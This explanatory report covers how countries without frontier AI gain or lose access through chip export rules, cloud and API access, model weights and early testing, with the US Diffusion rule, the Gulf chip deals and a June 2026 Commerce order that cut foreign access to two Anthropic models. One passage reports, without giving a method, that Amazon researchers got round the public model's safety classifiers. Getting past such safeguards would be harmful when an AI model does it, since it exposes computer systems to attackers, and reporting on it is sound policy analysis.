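# Trusted-partner arrangements for AI: how countries that do not build frontier systems gain or lose access

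## What is a trusted partner in AI, and what exactly is it given?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a trusted partner is a country, company or public body that a government or an AI developer has cleared for access that others do not get. The status matters because a few firms in the United States and China build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and prominent Chinese ones include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Almost everyone else imports what these firms make, and the two governments can restrict who abroad receives it. The United States and China are the producer states. An importing state is one that gets its frontier AI from abroad, even if it contributes a good deal to the supply chain.

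The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks government-backed AI projects around the world in its Sovereign AI Index. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, last updated in August 2026, 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, and companies there developed virtually all of the top-ranked models.

The 90 percent figure for the combined US and Chinese share is older than the date on the index suggests. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that counts AI hardware. In May 2025 its researchers estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of the chips that train and run AI) and China had 15 percent. Their dataset, since retired, covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of global capacity, according to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, but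 they thought the shares were broadly representative. A newer estimate, from October 2026, appears in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and relies on customs records and production data. It finds that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The methods differ too much for the gap between 90 and 82 percent to show a trend, and the evidence supports a range of about four-fifths to nine-tenths. Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

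For the claim about models, the CNAS analysts used LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. The Next Web (2026) reported that in March 2026 an Anthropic model led it with 1,503 points and a model from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had 1,464. These votes measure which answers people like, so they are weak evidence about who leads in the skills that worry governments, such as finding flaws in software. Still, no third country comes close on either count. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), 67 countries now have a government-backed AI project, and the models they have trained from scratch all lag far behind the frontier.

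### Five kinds of access

A partner may buy chips, rent computing capacity through the cloud, use a model through an interface, hold the model's weights, or test a model before its release. These five kinds of access fail in different ways and at very different speeds.

Of the things a partner is given, chips take the longest to lose. A producer government can stop the next shipment at once, by refusing permission or by writing to the manufacturer, but the chips already in a data centre in Oslo keep working. The damage grows over years as new models outgrow the old hardware, or sooner if the manufacturer ends repairs and software updates. The United States holds most of this power because American firms design most of the chips. Nvidia alone supplies 45 percent of the government-backed infrastructure projects on the CNAS list.

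A customer that rents computing capacity owns no hardware, so the cloud company can close its account within hours, either by its own choice or on its government's orders. A government can also act more slowly, by refusing new chips for the data centre. Some states have responded by building national data centres, but these run largely on American chips, servers and cloud software. The CNAS analysts note that these states still depend on American technology, only at a different layer.

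Use through an interface is the most common kind of access and the easiest to withdraw. The customer's software sends a question over the internet, usually through an API (application programming interface), to a model on someone else's servers and receives the answer. The developer can switch off this access, as can a cloud company that resells the model, and a government can order either of them to do so. The US Commerce Department did this on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic shut down two models worldwide within hours of receiving the department's letter. Two British academics, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that customers usually have no contractual remedy in such a case, because the provider has not withheld anything it was free to provide.

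Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them and has enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Nobody abroad can switch off a copy the partner holds itself. A government can forbid further transfers, and a developer can keep the next version to itself, so the partner's model becomes outdated but still works. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and many national projects start from one. Woodward and Rogoyski warn against treating Chinese open-weight models as permanent insurance, because Beijing could restrict future generations. If access is cut off, a copy in the partner's territory that an American cloud company controls is closer to an API than to a copy the partner holds itself.

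Early access means that a partner can examine a model, often with some safeguards off, before the public can use it. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, identify three groups that want it: governments, independent evaluators, and security specialists who look for flaws in their own systems. Developers mostly grant it one model at a time, so they can end it by leaving a partner out of the next round. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts two government versions. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may voluntarily show the American government a model ahead of every other trusted partner, and officials use a classified threshold to decide which models qualify. In the European Union, the AI Act gives the Commission's AI Office published powers to request information and to evaluate models itself. Early access is the only one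 of the five kinds of access that an importing jurisdiction has claimed in its own law. RUSI's analysts add, however, that developers are reluctant to open up to a regulator.

### The legal tools

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled good, technology or service to a foreign destination or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Many exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

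Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a conversation can count as a release, and so can a look at equipment that reveals how it works. Under the law, then, an engineer in California who shows a controlled design to a Brazilian colleague has exported it to Brazil. The destination is the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff.

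That colleague is a "foreign person". The statute's definition, reproduced on CustomsMobile, excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the regulations also count organisations not incorporated in the United States as foreign persons. A person's location does not matter, so a Japanese citizen on a work visa in Texas is a foreign person, while an American in Tokyo is not.

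BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule. It can move faster with an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for the exports described. The requirement binds that company immediately, without a period for public comment. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that BIS sent Nvidia such letters about sales to China as recently as 2025. The government does not publish the letters, and they often precede wider public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. An importing country can therefore lose access because of a letter that Commerce sent to an exporter and that the country has no right to read.

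It is disputed whether a foreigner who only uses a model receives an export. Commerce's letter of June 2026 rested on the view that they do. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things that such a control might cover. Of these, weights fit the law best because they are identifiable items that can be sent abroad, but someone who uses a model through an API never receives them.

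The second possible target is what the model writes. The regulations define technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. If a model explains to a user in Lyon how to build a controlled tool for cyberattacks, the explanation may be technology, and sending it to Lyon may be an export. The argument is plausible, but it covers only some answers. It supports a ban on all foreign use only if the developer's filters cannot block those answers, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether they could.

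The broadest claim is that access to the running model is an export, whatever the model writes. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, contradict this by treating remote use of software as not an export when no technology or source code is transferred. The cloud industry has long relied on them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, to give BIS this power, and infers that BIS does not yet have it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already claims. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* attributes the difficulty to the design of the law, which Congress and BIS built around separate transfers of an identifiable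 item, whereas an API is a service that anyone can call at any hour. These objections do not help foreign users when access is first cut, because Anthropic complied within hours and a court takes far longer to decide whether it had to.

### Who holds the trust

Governments attach trust to countries, to companies and to single sites, and these categories overlap only partly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule, since abandoned, that let chips go to 18 allied countries without the licences and quotas that applied to most others, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). Every eligible buyer in those countries benefited. The same rule revised a "validated end user" programme for data centres, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes. Under that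 programme, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security approves a data centre's operator in advance, so that chips can go to approved locations without a new application for each shipment. An approved site can be in a country that has no special status.

Trust in a company can extend to its foreign employees. When Commerce relaxed its June 2026 restrictions two weeks later, it lifted the licence requirement on one model for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees", according to the letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer at a listed American power company could therefore use the model, but a French power company could not, even though France is a US ally.

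Governments that sign a political declaration state what they intend to do, but gain no claim they could take to court. The Pax Silica declarations, a US-led series on AI supply chains that began in December 2025, are non-binding in this way. A licence, or a published exemption from needing one, has legal force while it lasts, but it is a permission under the producer state's law, which that state can change. Importing governments rarely hold anything firmer.

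### What one hospital depends on

Suppose a hospital in Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, uses an American model to draft letters to patients' family doctors. It buys the software from a Dutch supplier. The supplier reaches the model through an American cloud company, which runs it in a European data centre.

The hospital's access depends on six permissions from five parties, and it has a contract with one of them. Commerce has to allow the sale of the chips in that data centre, by granting a licence or by not requiring one. It also has to allow the export of the weights to Europe. (If the model stayed in Virginia, the hospital would depend instead on Commerce not treating the answers as exports.) The developer must let the cloud company offer the model in Europe, the cloud company must keep the supplier's account open, and the supplier must keep its product running. Dutch and European authorities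 must accept the way patient data travels and the use of such software in care.

Commerce also applied its June letter to Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a model could falter in the Netherlands because engineers in San Francisco had lost the right to work on it. Microsoft has promised its European customers to go to court if a government orders it to suspend its cloud services there, as RUSI's analysts note. That promise is useful, but the hospital would still need its letters written while the case went on. It would keep the chips in the data centre and probably the cloud account, but it would lose the model, and it could carry on only if its supplier had already tested another one on the same machines.

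### Producers that import, importers that produce

The Netherlands imports its frontier models, but it is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips. The firms that train those models could not get their chips without these machines. Taiwan is in a similar position on a larger scale. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on Taiwanese manufacturers, above all TSMC, to make them. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, expects any large shift of that work to the United States to take several years. South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply chemicals and chipmaking equipment.

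Trade figures give a rough idea of the size of these contributions. The Asset's *AI rewires trade*, which summarises a report by the credit insurer Allianz Trade, puts Taiwan's share of world trade in AI-related goods at 12 percent, South Korea's at 6 percent and Japan's at 3 percent. These shares are a poor guide to which countries are indispensable. Hong Kong has 11 percent, probably because so many goods pass through it, while a country with a modest share may make a part that no other country can.

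China is in a similarly mixed position, producing frontier models but depending on other countries for the means to make chips. Analysts at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argue that American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment keep Chinese firms from producing AI chips at scale. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. The United States controls more of the supply chain than any other country, but it also relies on chips and machines from overseas.

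"Producer" and "importer" are therefore matters of degree, and a state can be one for models and the other for hardware. South Korea is the clearest case. Its firms make memory for the world's AI chips, and a consortium under SK Telecom has trained a model of 519 billion parameters (weights) with government backing, partly to reduce reliance on foreign models. But the consortium used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips to train it.

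## How has the United States sorted countries for access to AI chips?

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that fixed how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and has since dealt with the largest foreign buyers one at a time. The rule is still the fullest ranking of importing countries that a producer country has published, and much of it remains in US regulations, though it is not enforced.

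Earlier controls mainly targeted China. From October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to send advanced chips there, and a year later it extended the requirement to other destinations, including the Gulf states. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion rule, BIS explained why it now wanted to control sales to all other countries. Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A large enough group of chips could train a model close to the frontier in any country, and a thief who copied the model's weights could send them anywhere immediately. Officials saw some risk even in an ally with good export controls.

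The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and then made exceptions. It measured chips in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The controls covered chips with at least 4,800 TPP, or at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 TPP, which is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

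### Three groups of countries

The most favoured group had 18 members besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose them because their governments had acted to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and because their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

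Buyers in these countries could get any number of chips without a licence if they signed a one-time certificate. They had to promise not to pass the chips to anyone outside the group, and not to rent outsiders enough computing capacity to train a model above the rule's threshold for weights. The exception also depended on where the buyer's parent company was based. A Portuguese company's data centre in Madrid would not have qualified, because Portugal was outside the group.

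The strictest limits applied to Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5 and which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS presumed that it would refuse any licence for them. It applied the same presumption to companies with a parent there, so a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia faced it too.

Every other country was in the middle group, including 17 of the 27 European Union member states and 19 of the 32 NATO members. Among them were Poland, Portugal, Greece, Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

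### What a middle-group country could buy

The rule barely affected small buyers in the middle group. Each could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, provided the exporter notified BIS. Larger orders needed a licence, which BIS would presumptively grant until the country reached its cap. After that, its policy was to refuse.

Poland, like every other country in its group, had a cap of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 through 2027. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count toward it. At 15,800 TPP per chip, the cap equaled 50,000 H100s, which is also the figure that Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* (2025) reports. Because BIS counted performance, a chip twice as powerful would have used up the allowance twice as fast.

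If the Polish government had assured Washington that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests, BIS could have raised the cap by up to 100 percent, from 50,000 to 100,000 H100s (1.58 billion TPP) over three years. No government obtained such an agreement in time. BIS's list of countries that had given these assurances was empty in January 2025, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), and still empty that July, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025).

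SK Telecom's consortium needed no more than 1,536 Nvidia chips, so a cap of 50,000 H100s left ample room for a national model on that scale, but it was far too low for a country that planned to sell computing capacity to the rest of the world, as the UAE did.

### The company route

A company could receive chips outside its host country's cap through the validated end user programme, which BIS had opened to data centres in October 2024. The Diffusion rule split the programme in two.

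Universal status was open to companies based in the United States or the 18 favoured countries. One approval allowed them to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed group, but they could place no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the favoured countries and no more than 7 percent in any one of the other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with computing power equal to a million H100s could therefore have put the equivalent of 70,000 in Poland, more than the whole country could have bought under licence.

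National status was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group, and it covered one country at a time. Each approved company had its own quota, which rose every quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set these quotas to keep each company about twelve months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. According to the BIS document *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips exported to either kind of validated company did not count toward the host country's cap.

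| Limit under the rule | TPP | In H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's purchases in a year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country with a full government agreement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One company with national status in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

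Approval came with demanding conditions. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) lists security standards for the building, the network and the staff, a full count of chips at each site every six months, and a ban on training models above the rule's threshold outside the favoured countries unless BIS agreed. BIS also considered whether an applicant had ended its dependence on advanced chips and network equipment from Chinese companies, and whether it had ties to military users. So to host a large amount of computing power, a middle-group state had to rely on American cloud companies or have a company of its own that was willing to run its data centres to American specifications.

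### The control on model weights

The Diffusion rule also put model weights under export control for the first time. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published them. Officials used the amount of computation as a proxy for ability because it correlates with performance and developers set it before training starts, though they accepted that better measures might appear.

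An exception allowed companies based in the 18 favoured countries to hold controlled weights anywhere outside the embargoed group if they met security standards due to take effect in January 2026. BIS's default was to refuse licences to companies based elsewhere. It reasoned that the effects of a single theft could be permanent, since weights can be copied with ordinary computers.

American export controls also extended to some foreign companies' models. If a company in Brazil or India had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, the weights would have been subject to the controls because the chips were a product of American technology. Few middle-group companies could have reached that scale under the quotas.

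The control exempted published weights and the weights of any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. Every strong open release would therefore have raised the threshold for control. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. If BIS had still been enforcing the control, it would have had to exempt the weights of every closed model that K3 could match on widely used benchmarks.

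BIS officials wrote that the rule placed no new restrictions on access through applications and APIs, and they expected the middle group to use frontier models that way. The control on model weights also did not apply to foreign staff of companies based in the United States or the favoured countries. In its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department took the opposite position on both points.

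### Objections and defence

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about limits on some member states, and argued that it was in America's interest for the whole EU to buy its chips freely. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland also protested against their place in the middle group. Goods move freely inside the EU's single market, but the certificate that buyers had to sign would have barred a German company from passing its chips to a Polish partner without American permission.

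Nvidia argued that the rule would control technology that was already widely available and would push customers towards competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a narrower case in February 2025, urging the Trump administration to keep the security standards for data centres but remove the caps on chip numbers. He argued that countries that could not count on American supply would look for another supplier, and that China would be ready to provide one. His point about reliable supply is a good one, since a data centre takes years to build and the caps ran only to 2027. His prediction about China was weak in the short run, because Huawei's output is so small beside Nvidia's that few customers could have switched.

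BIS had anticipated some of this and defended the three-year schedule of quotas as a source of predictability for industry. It also argued that the middle group could still develop any model short of the frontier. Anthropic publicly supported the rule but asked Commerce to tighten the licence-free allowance of 1,700 chips, because smugglers could exploit it by splitting orders among many small buyers.

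Neither side had results to cite, because the main provisions never took effect. The dispute shows most clearly how much the ranking itself offended governments. Hardly any of the countries that objected were near 50,000 H100s, but even an allied government that could expect never to reach its cap had to explain to voters why Washington trusted their country less than Spain.

### How the rule ended without a repeal

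BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Digital Policy Alert dates the announcement to 12 May, while BIS's later documents date it to 13 May. Commerce said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

An agency normally removes a published regulation by publishing another one. BIS instead told its staff not to enforce the rule, and said that it would formalise the rescission in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. More than a year later the text was still in place. In August 2026 the official online code contained both the exception for the 18 favoured countries, in the eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence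 Authorization (AIA)*, and the limits on where universal validated users may put their chips.

No general rule had replaced the Diffusion rule by July 2026. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace it and was concentrating on new rulemaking, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

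Officials therefore returned to an older way of grouping countries. BIS enforces the licence requirement for countries it lists for national security concerns, countries it lists for missile technology, and countries under arms embargoes. Members of these groups are exempt if they are also on certain lists of close partners. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland are in none of the three groups, so their companies can now buy any number of H100s without a licence. The end of the rule gave them more access than any agreement under it would have.

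A second licence requirement applies to companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country, wherever the companies are. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement still applied because it predates the Diffusion rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

One drawback of the method was that BIS still had to issue guidance a year after the announcement. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, agreed with dropping the rule but argued in the committee's *AI chipmaker end user restrictions undermined by loopholes* that the announcement had also left it unclear whether chip manufacturers such as TSMC still had to check certain customers outside China before shipping to them. Huawei had obtained millions of chip components from TSMC through a front company in 2023 and 2024.

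### The Gulf deals

The UAE and Saudi Arabia gained little from the end of the Diffusion rule, because BIS had required licences for AI chip exports to both countries since 2023 and continued to do so. President Trump visited both the week Commerce dropped the rule, and their governments announced AI agreements with him.

The UAE agreement provided for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned power supply of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would help to run it. According to the White House, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's, to prevent the chips from being diverted, and to fund data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. Press reports of the talks put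 the planned volume at up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, but neither government published a figure.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department gave Gulf companies their first large approvals. It authorised G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. By then Saudi Arabia had raised its pledged investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion.

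These approvals look less generous when compared with the rule they replaced. A GB300 has roughly two to four times the processing performance of an H100, depending on the number format, so 35,000 of them equal between 70,000 and 140,000 H100s. As a validated end user under the Diffusion rule, G42 could have held about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. A Gulf company willing to accept the security conditions therefore got about as many chips from the deal as the rule would have allowed, and got them later than it could have under the rule.

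In July 2026, BIS amended its regulations for the UAE alone. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) removed the country from the missile-technology group and added it to a list of close partners that can receive some military and space items without a licence. BIS justified the change in unusually political terms, citing military cooperation against Iran, the UAE's part in a recent American operation, more than a trillion dollars of Emirati investment in the United States, and an export control system that it described as a regional leader.

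For advanced chips, however, the country as a whole gained nothing. BIS went on requiring a licence for the UAE except where the recipient is on a list of approved bodies. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) reproduces the list:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
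- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

A private Emirati bank or hospital that wants its own advanced chips still needs a licence or a place on the list. The approved bodies no longer apply for licences, and there is no limit on how many chips they can get. Without new approvals for these bodies to add to the 35,000 chips approved in November 2025, outsiders will find it harder to know how many chips the UAE has.

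The authorisation for G42 and Core42 lasts less than nine months, expiring on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. Officials wrote that the two must become American companies by that date or apply again, but BIS did not explain what becoming an American company would involve. The condition goes further than anything in the Diffusion rule, which required a foreign company to prove that its data centres were secure but let it remain foreign.

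Saudi Arabia got no such rule. It remained in the missile-technology group, so Humain needs a licence for its chips.

### Packages for everyone else

Most importing countries cannot offer a campus or invest a trillion dollars. For them the administration set up the American AI Exports Program, which Commerce launched on 21 October 2025 under a July 2025 executive order. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the program aims to promote "full-stack" American packages abroad and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A package covers chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications in fields such as health care or farming.

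Companies, rather than countries, apply to the Trump administration's AI exports program. Firms form a consortium and propose a package, and the packages that Commerce accepts as priorities receive federal backing, according to Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025). Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach* (2025) reports that Commerce reviews proposals with the State, Defense and Energy departments and the White House science office, and that an interagency group on economic diplomacy then supports the packages selected. Officials added new financing, including a World Bank fund, at a summit in India in February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies*.

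Commerce took proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. It said in its Federal Register notice (2026) that it aimed to check each one for completeness within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that, so the last decisions were due in the second half of September. A chosen package must still comply with export controls. A foreign government that buys one gets American help with the sale and perhaps a loan, but no promise of a continued supply of chips or of the models that run on them.

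### The rule and the deals compared

On paper the Diffusion rule was far more predictable. A Polish company could look up its country's cap, the quota it might receive for each quarter through 2027, and the conditions for obtaining it. BIS also promised to publish how much of each country's cap had been used. But the schedule depended on the administration's support. The administration that issued the rule left office within a week, and its successor stopped enforcement within four months. BIS had also declined to set quotas beyond 2027.

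By contrast, nobody could have worked out in advance what the UAE would receive from its deals, and G42's present rights expire in April 2027. The deals are still somewhat predictable because both sides have invested money. An American official who cut off the Abu Dhabi campus would also cut off the American companies that are meant to run it, and might endanger Emirati investment in the United States. This protects the UAE, but the protection depends on current American interests and would weaken if they changed.

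A negotiated deal can be slower than a general rule. The UAE waited six months for its first large approval and fourteen months for the rule that made approvals unnecessary. Under the Diffusion rule, an ordinary middle-group buyer would have needed no negotiation below 1,700 H100s a year, and above that could have expected approval until its country reached the cap. For new applicants to the UAE list, the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. A decision at that level is quick when the applicant matters to Washington, but the regulation sets no fixed standard that an applicant could meet and then rely on.

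The rule's weakest point with allies was that it treated them unequally, but it gave every country in the middle group the same cap. India and Malta could therefore import the same number of chips, which came to one H100 for about every 11 Maltese and one for every 29,000 Indians. But each government knew that no neighbour had privately negotiated a higher cap, and any of them could ask to have its cap doubled on the same grounds. Under the deals, what a country receives depends on what it can offer, and its rank under the old rule matters much less. The clearest sign is China, which had been in the bottom group. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing sales to China case by case for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, a more capable relative of the H100 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A year earlier, officials had presumed they would refuse those sales.

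The countries in between are better off now than they would be under a cap or a deal, but their position is less secure than it looks. A Swiss or Polish company needs no licence today because BIS has chosen not to enforce a requirement that, like the caps, is still in the regulations. Officials could resume enforcement with another announcement.

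## How were allies cut off from US frontier models in June 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two American AI models in one evening. The order applied equally to Britain and Russia. Users abroad regained access to one of the models on 1 July, after Commerce lifted the restriction worldwide. The Diffusion rule, by contrast, would have limited chip sales country by country over three years.

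### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable, the version for the general public, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that could help an attacker. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws.

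Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had already helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release. Anthropic had also given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, so they could scan their own systems, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

Officials moved against the models because Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and officials feared this could help people attack computer systems. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House on 12 June, PBS reported. Officials then urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and made no promise, according to unnamed officials in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White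 House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. If that is right, officials reversed their approval within three days.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, wherever they were. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*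 (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo.

Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone. People do not normally prove their citizenship when they open an account with an AI company, and a US business account may serve people of several nationalities.

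The immediate harm was smaller than some commentary suggested. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* describes British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers who had built Fable into their work and lost it without warning. But Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked, so most of these users could go back to what they had used the week before. Governments were alarmed because Washington could do the same to a model their countries had come to rely on.

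An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the restrictions might end within weeks, once the government had hardened its national security apparatus. This suggests that at least some officials meant the restrictions to be temporary. Anthropic's customers abroad had no official statement to that effect.

### The summit at Evian

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies that includes the United States, held its annual summit at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. The leaders of six allied countries met President Trump there three days after their citizens lost access to the models.

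Keir Starmer's government had already spent the weekend lobbying the White House to exempt Britain, but a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of that, according to The Next Web. Administration officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for every country at once, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

On 16 June an official told the *New York Post* that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to a repost, Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the order, which already distinguished people by nationality and left Americans free to use both models. If the danger lay in Fable's safeguards, an American could exploit them as easily as a Briton. If it lay in the users, it made sense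 to ask which foreigners were dangerous.

That same day, three diplomatic sources told Reuters that G7 leaders were discussing a way around the ban that would give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Reuters credited the *Financial Times* with the first report. Delegates had raised the idea with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, around the opening dinner on Monday.

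One source said the partners could be countries or companies. If France were the partner, any French hospital might qualify, and the French government would presumably have to vouch for how its people used the models. If the partners were companies, the Commerce Department could admit one French bank and leave out another, and the French government would have no formal say. The diplomats had not settled the question, and no government published a proposal.

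Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, led the talks and planned to press for European access, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). In public he accepted part of Washington's reasoning, saying that governments had to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and from people who could threaten their cyber security, but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies" (Macron, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). He wanted democratic countries' security agencies to work together first, to create "a smooth government-to-government relationship", as the Associated Press quoted him in Newsday (2026).

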